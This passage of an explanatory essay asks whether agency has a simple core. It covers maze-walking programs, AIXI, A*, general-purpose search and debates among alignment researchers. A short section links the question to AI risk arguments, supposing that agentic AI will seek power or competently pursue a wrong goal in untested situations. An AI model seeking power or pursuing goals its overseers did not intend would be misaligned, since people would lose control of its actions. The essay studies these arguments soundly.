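# Whether agency has a simple core, and what the answer means for arguments about AI risk

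## What "a simple core of agency" means

Agency is the ability to achieve particular outcomes in varied circumstances. A person who misses the train and takes the bus instead shows agency, while a stone rolling downhill does not, even though it reliably reaches the bottom. Companies now sell AI systems as "agents" because they take a task in ordinary language, choose their own steps and continue until they finish or fail. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about what produces this ability. Some think that capable agents share a simple core, one compact mechanism that accounts for most of what they can do. Others think that agency is a collection of separate skills with no common mechanism, and so is not a natural kind.

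The word "agency" has no settled meaning. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reserves it for software that runs over long periods, decides for itself when to act, pursues goals and works in open surroundings. Other fields use the word differently. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) gives the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest way through a maze to food without a brain or nervous system. A control theorist describes it as a set of feedback loops with minimal agency. A developmental biologist sees clear goal-directed behaviour, while a cognitive scientist may deny that it has any agency, because it has little or no memory and no representation of a goal. Hallgren concludes that calling something an agent means choosing a way to model it, and that the choice is good if it predicts well.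 This is a sensible way to use the word, but it doesn't settle the dispute over a simple core, which is about what goes on inside the things we call agents.

Most of the vocabulary comes from two older ideas. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recounts that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who helped to found cybernetics, showed that a machine can pursue a goal by sensing the gap between the present state and a target state and acting to shrink it. A thermostat does this. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed a richer idea, the "cognitive map", an internal organisation of experience that lets an animal act flexibly when its surroundings vary. The modern term is "world model", an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions.

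A goal here is the outcome that a system's actions serve, whether or not the system holds any description of it. Planning means working out where a course of action would lead before taking it, and choosing on that basis. Search means looking through options for one that passes a stated test. Much planning uses search, but not necessarily by listing every possible action and scoring each one. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem*, objects to that common picture of search. For example, someone planning a long drive settles on the motorway first and leaves the side streets for later, and never looks at most of the possible routes. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "take the motorway", that works in some situations without the system having to work out consequences.

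A general planner is a procedure that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a procedure is retargetable, meaning that one can make it serve a new goal by changing only the input goal. Its opposite is a bundle of heuristics, a system whose competence comes from many specialised rules rather than a shared planner.

### Three programs in a maze

Suppose that three programmers each write a program to walk from the entrance of a maze to a marked square.

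One program is a table that lists a move for each square, such as "turn left here". It only looks up the move for the square it is on.

Another has a few rules. It heads for the goal, and if a wall blocks the way, it follows the wall until the way toward the goal opens again. It keeps no map and senses only the nearest walls and the direction of the goal.

The last one has a map and searches it for a path. It marks the squares one step from its current square, then the squares one step beyond those, and so on until it marks the goal. Then it traces the path back from the goal to its current square and walks that path to the goal.

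All three programs get the walker to the goal in the mazes they were written for, and if the corridors are simple enough, they produce the same moves. If someone then moves the goal to another corner, the table still leads the walker to the old square, because the old goal is implicit in every entry and can't be corrected in one place. The rules take the direction of the goal as an input, so the walker sets off the right way and often gets there. But a dead end that points toward the goal can trap it, because the rules lead it a few steps out and then send it back in as soon as the way toward the goal opens. The path search needs only the goal's new position to return a new route.

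Moving the walls separates the programs differently. If somebody bricks up a corridor, the table sends the walker into the bricks. The rules don't depend on a map, so a walker following them can still get around the new wall and, with luck, reach the goal. The path search finds the best available detour if its map shows the new wall. With the old map, it returns a route through the bricks and may do worse than the rules. A general planner's generality is therefore limited by the world model it uses.

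Rules can also be surprisingly effective. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) notes that "stay against the left wall" solves every maze that has no loops, yet nobody would credit this rule with interesting agency. He concludes that success is weak evidence of what is inside a system until the tests are varied enough to rule out such simple solutions.

### Behaviour and structure

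An observer who saw only the moves on the familiar mazes could not tell the three programs apart. This illustrates the difference between agent-like behaviour and agent structure. Altair describes agent-like behaviour as diverting events from their default course; the more specific the target a system hits, the more agentic its behaviour. Agent structure means internal parts that model the world, compare outcomes and choose actions. Altair's working hypothesis has three such parts: a world model, a planning module, and a representation of the agent's values, used to rank outcomes. In the path-search program these are the map, the search and the marked square, while the table has none of them.

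Computer science offers plainer cases. Quicksort and bubble sort, two standard sorting methods, return the same list by different steps, and *Behavior versus structure* points out that there are infinitely many algorithms for every function a computer can calculate. It also argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent structure guarantees that it will. The maze supports the first claim. The second is too strong, as the walker with the outdated map shows, though it is closer to true for a planner that notices its errors and corrects its map.

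*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues for something like inspecting a system's internals, because inferring agency from outward performance alone is circular if that performance is also what defines agency. But the internals may not divide into recognisable parts. In a comment on Wentworth's post, the researcher Alex Flint sketched an agent that improves its plan against one sample of possible worlds after another and never stores an overall picture of the world. Given time, it settles on the same plan as an agent with a separate model and planner, yet someone reading its machine code would struggle to tell which part was which. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures inherit whatever their formal definition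 of a goal assumes, and probes of internal states depend on how one interprets those states. This may be right about a single yes-or-no verdict, but it is less of a problem for narrower questions, since anyone can move the goal or the walls and see what the walker does next.

### How a network comes by its algorithm

A programmer chose the method for each maze program, but nobody chooses the method for a neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI agents. A network is a very large formula that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. Its designers choose the layout of the formula, the data and a score. Training then runs the network on some examples, computes the score, calculates which small change to each weight would improve it, and changes all the weights slightly in that direction. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. For a language model,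 the score at first measures how well it predicts the next piece of a text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it may measure whether the model completed a task. Training never specifies a method. Any setting of the weights that scores well will do, so a network trained to walk mazes might end up with the table, the rules, the path search or some mixture that no programmer would write. Chai and Railton (2025) make the same point in *Agency in Humans and AI*, where they say that the large models on which developers build AI agents come from generic learning algorithms and a great deal of data, without rules programmed in advance.

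Whether agency has a simple core matters for arguments about AI risk because many of them, as Altair observes, first describe a particular kind of model and then argue that training is likely to produce it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reduces one such argument to two steps, that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic systems will seek power. A system that plans competently for the wrong goal could keep doing so in situations nobody tested, while a bundle of heuristics is more likely to falter there, though it can do harm in other ways.

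### Four claims under one phrase

People who speak of a simple core of agency may mean any of four things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

"A simple core of agency" may mean that a short mathematical theory describes ideal agents. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the best-known example, a theoretical agent called AIXI whose definition fits on one line. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and weights a program of ℓ bits by 2^(−ℓ), so simpler worlds count for more. It then looks ahead through all possible actions and responses to the end of its life, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter sees no reason to assume that ideal rational behaviour lacks a short description, since one-line formulas generate endlessly intricate fractals.

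AIXI has a short definition, but no computer can run it. Hutter calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". He believed it was limit-computable, meaning that some program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, without ever indicating that it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, but that a version allowed to fall slightly short of the optimum is. Cut-down approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still describes practical, scalable algorithms as elusive. It compares the situation to thermodynamics, which does not provide the plans for a modern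 engine.

So it is a further claim that one compact algorithm can plan for many goals fast enough to be useful. The claim is true for mazes, where path search is such an algorithm, but it is in doubt for less tidy settings such as a hospital or a market. Flint remarks that a general modelling and planning program connected to real sensors and motors today would do nothing of interest, because it is too slow. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, however much computing power one supplies. The gains came from heuristics and learned estimates that shrink the search space. A planner that relies on many such aids may still be general, but whether it is still compact depends on whether one counts the aids as part of the planner or as part of what it knows.

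Even if a compact general planner exists, training may not find it. Programmers have had path-search algorithms for decades, but a network trained on one maze with one fixed goal doesn't need to learn one, because a lookup table of moves earns the same score. *Searching for Search* expresses deep uncertainty about which algorithms we should expect neural networks to learn, and even about what counts as "search". Genewein and colleagues also treat how far reinforcement learning teaches models to make decisions internally as an open question. They raise the possibility that the planning happens in the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop of actions. The whole system would then plan even though training had put no planner into the network.

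Finally, "simple core" can be a claim about performance: agentic abilities rise together, so that a system which improves at one improves at the rest. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that make up basic agency:

- representing the environment, oneself and the available actions
- having goals and directing resources at them
- attaching expected values to actions
- deciding between actions
- planning, and monitoring one's own progress
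- learning from outcomes that differ from expectation
- doing all this without outside control

One view treats agency as several separate scales, so that an agent has a profile rather than a single rank. A sponge larva swims toward light and dodges threats but cannot plan; a robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room. The scales need not rise together, even in a system that has learned a general planner. If the system uses the same path search with an excellent map of a city's streets and a poor model of how people respond to requests, it will plan deliveries well and negotiations badly. Abilities can also rise together without a planner, because a larger training run provides more practice at everything. Test scores that rise together are therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism unless something rules out extra practice as the explanation.

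## The case for a simple core

The best-known statement of this position comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he asserts that there is "a relatively simple core structure that explains why complicated cognitive machines work". Without it, he thinks, the world would contain many unrelated special-purpose solutions and nothing we could call general intelligence. In his view, this structure also explains how people could land on the Moon with brains that evolved to deal with quite different problems, because it works in any orderly environment.

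Yudkowsky expects training to push very different systems toward this core. Training corrects false beliefs about the environment, because they lead to wrong predictions, and it also corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs. Questions such as "what is the environment like?" and "which of my actions would bring this about?" have roughly one right answer each, so systems that start out very different should end up similar. He doesn't expect the same of goals, because the environment doesn't correct them in the same way.

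An analogy with arithmetic in the same MIRI essay helps show what he means by a core. Suppose a system has practised so many sums that its machinery now follows the rules of arithmetic. Somebody then tries to teach it that 222 + 222 = 555 without changing its other answers. The lesson may hold on the practice examples, but it will probably break on new ones, because the rules that give the right answer everywhere else give 444 here. One entry in a lookup table could be changed without this problem, since the entries are independent.

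### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky argued for the core in a written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. Ngo had suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that theorem proving is less separate from other abilities than it seems to people who don't know what it requires. No part of the human brain evolved for mathematics, so people prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people. This suggests to him that these tasks share a good deal of machinery. Mathematicians also pursue goals all the time, as when they prove a smaller result on the way to a larger one. Scientists do this even more, because to design an experiment they have to search for a set-up that would let them distinguish between two hypotheses.

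Yudkowsky called the shared machinery "deep problem-solving patterns" and contrasted it with the memorised shallow patterns he saw in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A shallow pattern works only near the examples it came from. He and Ngo roughly agreed that one could test for shallow patterns by giving the system a case slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky wanted to use the example of a model that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle. He then conceded that, judging by Codex, OpenAI's programming model, the two problems were more closely related than his example implied.

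Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is an AI that only ever drives red cars. Its work never requires it to drive a blue one, but it could do so with almost no change. An engineer could in principle build a driver that works only in red cars, but Yudkowsky expects the first driver that training finds to work in blue cars too. He believes that designing tiny machines and manipulating people are related in much the same way, though less obviously. The analogy explains this claim but doesn't support it. We know that colour is irrelevant to driving because we know how driving works, and nobody has a comparable account of what engineering shares with manipulation. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had tried to explain the connection to several people, with little success.

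A stronger argument of his is that even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, because the world is complicated. A rulebook for reaching the goal would need instructions for a vast number of situations, whereas an agent that models the world and searches for actions needs only the goal, the model and the search. He thinks this is why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The argument gives us a reason to expect planners to be shorter than rulebooks once the situations vary enough. But it doesn't establish how long the model is, and in a setting like a hospital the model might take up most of the program.

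Yudkowsky also cited GPT-3 as evidence for his side. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that AI systems would need separate training for each domain, but GPT-3 covered many domains with a simpler design than even Yudkowsky had expected. Yet Yudkowsky also held that GPT-3 relied mostly on memorised shallow patterns. If he was right about both, a system can have wide abilities without the core, which weakens the inference from wide human abilities to a core in people. He partly allowed for this, saying that a system with enough memorised patterns and enough search might prove a famous conjecture without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

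### The argument from human evolution

People are the only clear example of general intelligence, so holders of this view rely heavily on how people came to have it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in 2025 in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One part of the supplement, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, compares people with the peregrine falcon, which dives through the air at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the sea's surface. Neither animal could survive the other's dive. People have built machines that go faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale, although human ancestors had no practice at either kind of diving.

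The reference article *General intelligence* notes that humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet learn a far greater variety of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The article proposes that some set of factors in the human brain adds up to a "central cognitive capability" for learning new domains. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives sharper examples: people can learn astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, though evolution put no pressure on anyone to learn either.

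The argument for a simple core starts from natural selection, which could favour only abilities that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Astrophysics wasn't one of them, but people can do it, so some of the abilities that selection favoured must work far beyond the problems that shaped them. And since people differ so little from chimpanzees genetically, whatever evolution added was probably not very complicated.

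Human abilities clearly extend beyond the problems that shaped them, but the case that a simple mechanism explains this is weaker. A small genetic difference limits how much evolution added to the chimpanzee's brain, but that brain could already see, remember, control a body and keep track of rivals, and the addition may depend on all of these abilities. The use of old abilities for new subjects doesn't settle the matter either. No species evolved to prove theorems, so any species that proves them must use abilities that evolved for other purposes, whether it has one general mechanism or twenty specialised ones.

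Some versions of the argument rely on a stronger claim than they need. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that human cognition is "universally capable", because people have mastered systems with very different rules, such as balls and the particles inside them, or grammar and storytelling. It adds that people can use pen and paper when a system is too big to hold in mind. This doesn't show that human cognition is universal, because if there were a subject no human could understand, we might never notice it. *General intelligence* claims only that people have much more widely applicable intelligence than chimpanzees, which is enough for the argument.

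### Defining intelligence by the work it does

Yudkowsky and Soares also clarify what the core is supposed to be in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the 2025 supplement, where they compare intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but they all turn other forms of energy into motion. Intelligence likewise does two kinds of work, predicting what will happen and steering events toward some outcomes. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmate, though neither resembles a human brain inside.

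Yudkowsky and Soares base this division on mathematical results. For prediction, they point to a rule that scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting honest probabilities, and their score is the same whether the sky's colour and the wetness of the ground are treated as one question or two. Good predictors who start with the same information should therefore come to agree. For steering, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It implies, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities for its beliefs and a utility function, a scale that ranks outcomes and measures how they trade off. The theorem does not specify the utility function, so two excellent planners may steer toward opposite ends.

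In one example of waste, Aesop's fox jumps for some grapes, fails, and decides that they were sour. If he later refuses to buy the same grapes for almost nothing, either he wasted energy on the jump or he is now missing a bargain. He would have done better not to let his failure to reach the grapes change his belief about their taste. In the discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky called the property the fox lacks "coherence". He thinks that training that removes such mistakes one by one makes a system's parts work together, even if nothing inside the system enforces this overall.

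On this reading, the simple core is more like the laws of thermodynamics than like a part found in every engine. This makes the position easier to defend, because the wide variety of minds no longer counts against it, but also less informative about AI systems. The theorem constrains what an agent chooses but not how it chooses. For example, a lookup table that always gives the best move in a fixed maze wastes nothing, yet it has no beliefs or plans. To predict that training will produce something like a planner, Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that a system can cope with a wide enough range of situations only if it models the world and searches for actions.

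Other parts of the supplement tend to support that premise. *The Road to Wanting* describes "wantlike" behaviour in things as simple as thermostats and amoebas, and asks why natural selection repeatedly produces it. *Resources for Chapter 3* holds that AI systems that do impressive enough things will tend to behave as though they want things, anticipating obstacles, adapting when circumstances change and keeping to their target, whether or not they have anything like feelings.

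Yudkowsky and Soares thought that the AI systems of 2025 still relied partly on shallow patterns. *The Shallowness of Current AIs* mentions KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which fell for a predictable series of moves that would not have fooled an amateur. Language models could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they gave the trick answer to a well-known riddle about a doctor even after someone had removed the trick. Failures like these fit the distinction between deep and shallow patterns. But one could count every failure as shallowness and every success as depth, so the distinction is most useful when someone predicts which tasks a shallow system will fail.

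### The General Problem Solver

If there is a compact mechanism for planning, a programmer might be able to write it down. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon tried this in 1957 with a program called the General Problem Solver. They wanted to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge about any particular problem. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action isn't possible yet, the program sets a subgoal of making it possible and applies the same method to that.

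Newell and Simon explained this with the example of a parent who has to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present state and the goal is distance. A car reduces distance, but this car needs a new battery to start. Getting a battery becomes the subgoal, so the parent contacts a garage.

By the end of the 1960s, the program had handled eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and integration in calculus. But for each one, a person had to describe the task in the program's notation, list the possible actions, and say which actions reduced which differences. People could do this for puzzles but not for most practical problems. Without good guidance, the number of possible action sequences grew far too quickly to search. Work on the program stopped, and many AI researchers turned to programs that held extensive expert knowledge of one field.

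The General Problem Solver shows that a planning method can be short and retargetable and still be of little use. Its method was general, but people supplied the problem descriptions and the guidance that made it work.

### Wentworth's general-purpose search

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed an answer to the problem of guidance. He calls a general planner "general-purpose search". It does not have to solve every problem, and it covers only the search for a plan, not gathering information, updating the world model or carrying out the plan.

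As evidence that such a process exists, Wentworth describes a colleague who took on a wide range of jobs over a couple of years, most of them only once, and did them decently. The colleague can't have had practised rules for jobs he had never done.

A general-purpose search process can also call itself to solve subproblems. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A procedure that only finds routes to Seattle couldn't solve it. So even a system with a single final goal has a use for a search process that accepts many goals, because it can apply the process to each subgoal.

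But efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics tend to be specialised. If every new task required new ones, the search would hardly count as general. Wentworth replies that there are general ways of producing heuristics. The one he explains is relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first consider only time, which leaves only a few gaps in the calendar. After picking one, they bring back the other constraints, such as which shop is nearby at that hour and how to get the frozen food home before it melts.

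He also argues that heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. "Find a free slot first" is a good way for a busy person to begin planning a meeting, a holiday or an evening at the cinema, but it is useless for all three if the person's calendar is empty. Heuristics carry over between goals because the same constraints, such as physical laws, working hours and a bank balance, limit nearly everything a person might try to do. Distant parts of the world also tend to affect each other through only a few summary quantities, so ways of controlling those quantities help with many goals. A planner can therefore learn its heuristics once for an environment and reuse them, along with saved solutions to common subproblems.

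### A* on a small map

Wentworth's main example is A*, a path-search algorithm that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. It is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose that we want the shortest drive from town A to town G, and that the map has these roads:

- A to B, 50 km
- A to C, 40 km
- B to D, 30 km
- C to E, 30 km
- D to G, 38 km
- E to G, 110 km

A* keeps a list of towns that it knows how to reach but hasn't yet explored. It gives each town n a score:

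f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. For h(n), we can use the straight-line distance to G, which is 65 km from B, 80 from C, 35 from D and 95 from E. At each step, A* explores the town with the lowest score and adds that town's neighbours to the list.

| Town explored | Towns added, with scores | Towns now on the list |
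|---|---|---|
| A | B: 50 + 65 = 115; C: 40 + 80 = 120 | B, C |
| B | D: 80 + 35 = 115 | D, C |
| D | G: 118 + 0 = 118 | G, C |
| G | none, since this is the goal | C |

A* returns the route through B and D, which is 118 km long. It can stop there because any other route goes through C and must be at least 120 km, since no road is shorter than a straight line. It never explores C or looks at E. A search without the estimate would have explored C first, because C is closer to A, and then E before D.

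This small program has the features that Wentworth describes. It finds the way to G by first finding ways to B and D. To plan a drive to E, we change only the destination, and the program then measures straight lines to E. The straight-line estimate comes from relaxing the constraint that cars must stay on roads. It depends on the environment but hardly on the goal, because it helps with most journeys on an ordinary road map but not with, say, moderating an online debate.

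A* avoids listing every possible plan, but it helps less with the difficulty that stopped the General Problem Solver. We gave A* its map and noticed for ourselves that ignoring the roads would leave an easy problem with an informative answer. Since the late 1990s, planning programs have been able to find such simplifications themselves. Given a formal description of the available actions, they can get estimates by pretending that no action undoes the effect of another. But someone still has to write the description. Wentworth calls relaxation an existence proof that general ways of producing heuristics are possible, and it proves no more than that. He separately argues that training favours compact solutions and will therefore tend to find general-purpose search.

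### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI approaches the question from the opposite direction. It has no heuristics and no map, and it ignores all limits on computing power. At step k, it chooses its action by this formula:

```
a_k = arg max   Σ    ...  max   Σ     (r_k + ... + r_m)    Σ    2^(−ℓ(q))
         a_k  o_k r_k     a_m  o_m r_m                     q
```

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m. The symbols have these meanings:

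- k is the present step, and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- a, o and r are an action, an observation and a reward, each with the number of its step.
- q is a computer program that stands for one way the world might work.
- U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. It runs q on the agent's actions and prints the observations and rewards that would follow.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.
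- Σ means "add up over all the possibilities written underneath", max means "take the value for the best action", and arg max means "return the action that has the best value".

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI considers one complete future, finds every program that would print the actual past followed by that future, and adds up their weights. It learns only by discarding programs that contradict the past. It multiplies the total weight by the reward it would collect from now on in that future. Then it works back from the last step to the present, summing over everything the world might do and choosing the best action at each of its own turns.

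Suppose only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has weight 2^(−10) and the longer one 2^(−13), so the shorter counts eight times as much. In the shorter program's world, the left lever pays 1 coin and the right lever pays nothing. In the longer program's world, the left lever pays nothing and the right lever pays 5 coins. The left lever scores 8 × 1 = 8 and the right lever scores 1 × 5 = 5, so with one pull remaining AIXI pulls the left lever. If the right lever paid 10 coins instead of 5, it would score 10 and AIXI would pull it.

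The formula contains nothing about levers, mazes or chess, yet it covers learning, prediction and planning for any task that rewards can express.

No computer can run AIXI, partly because the last sum includes programs that run forever without printing anything, and no general procedure can identify all of them. The planning is also infeasible. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses, each step multiplies the number of futures by 100, so looking twenty steps ahead means considering 10^40 of them. Hutter designed a restricted version that considers only programs up to length l and running time t, but its computing time per step grows with t × 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, 2^l is about 10^301.

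*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* counts the lack of effective approximations to AIXI as evidence, possibly slight, that effective general intelligence is impossible, though it still favors the view that it is possible. I would put the difficulty differently. AIXI is simple because it uses unlimited computation to do what real agents must do some other way. All the complexity of real agents may come from those other methods, in which case we can learn little about real agents from a simple ideal.

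### Theories of bounded agents

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy is trying to close this gap through her learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme to develop a theory of agents with limited knowledge and computing power. She accepts Yudkowsky's claim about a simple core and, for closely related reasons, thinks that "agent" and "values" are natural concepts that mathematics can make precise.

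Much of this work measures an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward it collected and the reward that the best available policy would have collected:

Regret(T) = (best policy's expected reward over T steps) − (agent's expected reward over T steps)

An agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per step then shrinks toward zero. Suppose one lever pays a coin more than another, and an agent pulls the worse lever 100 times in its first 10,000 pulls and 200 times in its first 40,000. Its regret has doubled, but its average loss per pull has fallen from 1% of a coin to 0.5%. An imperfect agent can meet this standard, and we can check whether it does without looking inside it.

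AIXI also assumes that one of its programs describes the world exactly. A real agent is much smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't hold an exact description. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. In place of one probability distribution, each hypothesis H is a set of them, and the agent chooses the policy π that does best in the worst case the set allows:

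π* = arg max_π min_(μ in H) E_μ,π[total reward]

Here μ is one distribution from the set, and E is the expected value when the agent follows π and the world follows μ. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, an agent might rely on a kettle boiling within five minutes without having any theory of the electricity grid.

In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a broad class of problems of this kind, in which the world may pick from the set as an adversary would. Their bounds improved on earlier ones in two special cases, one of them reinforcement learning with few enough states to list in full. This work answers the complaint that AIXI needs a perfect hypothesis. It does not yet answer the complaint that AIXI needs impossible amounts of computation, because Appel and Kosoy did not address how much computation their agent would need.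 The second complaint matters more for whether a compact planner can be useful.

Kosoy's reply to *AGI Ruin* suggests that a practical system might have one part that learns a model of the world from data and another that searches that model for plans. The search would need only computing time, not new data, to handle a new situation, so its success there would depend on whether the model still held. She doesn't think present systems generalise well enough for this. She also points out that nobody knows which assumptions about the world deep learning makes when it generalises from its training data. Until someone works that out, the theory can't predict whether a trained network will contain a planner.

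## The case that agency has no single mechanism

Everyone in this dispute accepts that people can plan for an enormous variety of ends. Sceptics of the simple core deny that one compact mechanism explains this. Some make the strong claim that capable agents share no planning machinery at all and that "agency" is only a name for the results. Others make the weaker claim that agents share something, but that it is either complicated or too simple to explain much of their ability to plan. Sceptics often talk as if they held the strong claim, but most of their arguments support only the weaker one.

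### Is "agent" a natural kind?

The philosopher SJ Beard argues that agency is not a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is rather than what interests us. Beard holds that it needs either a clear boundary around its members or a clear property that things can have to different degrees. Gold is a natural kind because every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does, whereas "weed" is not, because a weed is just a plant that somebody wants to get rid of.

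Beard took the idea from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit imagined surgeons who transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. He thought that once we know all the facts about memory, character and what caused what, there is nothing further to find out about which of them is the original man. In ordinary life, "the same person" is a good summary of those facts because they occur together, but after the surgery they no longer do, and the summary fails. In Beard's view, "agent" similarly summarises facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. Those facts occur together well enough in people, but they may not in an AI system. For example, a language model can draw up a good plan in one conversation and, unless someone gives it a memory, retain nothing of it in the next.

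Beard worries that people who treat agency as a natural kind also assume that real agents maximise utility, so that every agent we have met, including ourselves, looks like a flawed attempt at one. The usual argument for this assumption, that anyone who doesn't maximise utility can lose out through a series of trades, takes for granted that an agent ranks every pair of options. Suppose a good writer has no preference between her career and a good lawyer's, but doesn't consider them equal either. A trader might hope to move her from writing to law, and then from law to a slightly worse career in writing. She can avoid this by only switching to a career she prefers to her current one. One can still describe her as maximising something, but that description fits almost any behaviour.

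The example shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without a single scale of value. But like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, it concerns what an agent chooses, not how it chooses.

Critics replied that Beard had left "natural kind" undefined. By one common standard, which goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is natural enough if it is useful to science, and agency meets that standard about as well as many concepts in biology. Beard conceded that our interests partly determine which boundaries we call clear, and that "natural kind" is therefore probably not a natural kind either. Critics also said that Beard's real target was utility maximisation, which is a theory of rationality, not agency. Beard accepted the distinction but thought that people often tacitly assume agents will try to become rational.

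The argument from selection is harder to answer. An animal that can sense, move and handle objects does better if its movements bring about what it needs, so evolution keeps producing goal-directed animals, and reinforcement learning does something similar to programs. Beard answers that evolution often settles for solutions that are good enough. Both points can be true, because selection acts on results, whatever mechanism produces them. Agency could then be like engines in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison, a valid category whose members obey common laws but share no common mechanism.

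The philosopher Elijah Millgram has also argued that agency has no nature of its own. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, draws the milder conclusion from such arguments that agency is an "essentially contested" kind, as art is. That fits the long quarrel over definitions, but people can disagree about what counts as agency and still agree on how a particular agent works. Walden and Beard remove one reason to expect a single mechanism, which is that we use one word for all agents, but neither gives evidence that agents contain many mechanisms.

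### Momentum and fitness

Even if agency has common laws, they may not be simple. In 2018 Richard Ngo used the term "realism about rationality" for an outlook that expects intelligence to have a simple and powerful theory, as momentum does in physics. Ngo thought intelligence was more like biological fitness. Any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write a short formula that calculates an organism's fitness from its traits, because the answer depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

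This gave him an answer to the argument from the range of human abilities. Rabbits did extremely well in Australia, where they had not evolved, but nobody concludes from this that fitness has a simple formula. He also refused to count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, just as he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology. The laws of physics cover every living thing, but they don't help explain why rabbits did well.

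Critics pointed out that biologists do have a mathematical theory of fitness. If the carriers of one gene variant leave 1% more offspring than the carriers of another, the ratio of the first variant to the second doubles in about 70 generations, whatever the variants do. The correction is fair, but most of Ngo's argument still holds, because this theory predicts how fast an advantage spreads without explaining the advantage itself. A theory of agency might be simple in the same way and leave most of any particular agent's competence unexplained.

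One argument in the discussion that followed was that algorithms don't generally become simpler as they become better. The school method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. It multiplies two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, but needs more additions and is much harder to remember. The methods with the lowest known exponents, around 2.37, are far more complicated still, and are useless for tables of any realistic size. If planning is like this, the simplest planner and the best planner are different programs, and training that rewards performance may not favour the simple one. Someone who believes agency has a simple core can answer that the school method already works. Still, the example supports the weak claim that what capable agents share may not be simple.

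Ngo has since changed his mind dramatically, and now holds something very close to the outlook he was criticising.

### Hanson on tools and content

Robin Hanson's scepticism comes from economics. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. The answer depends partly on whether competence comes from a few big insights or many small ones.

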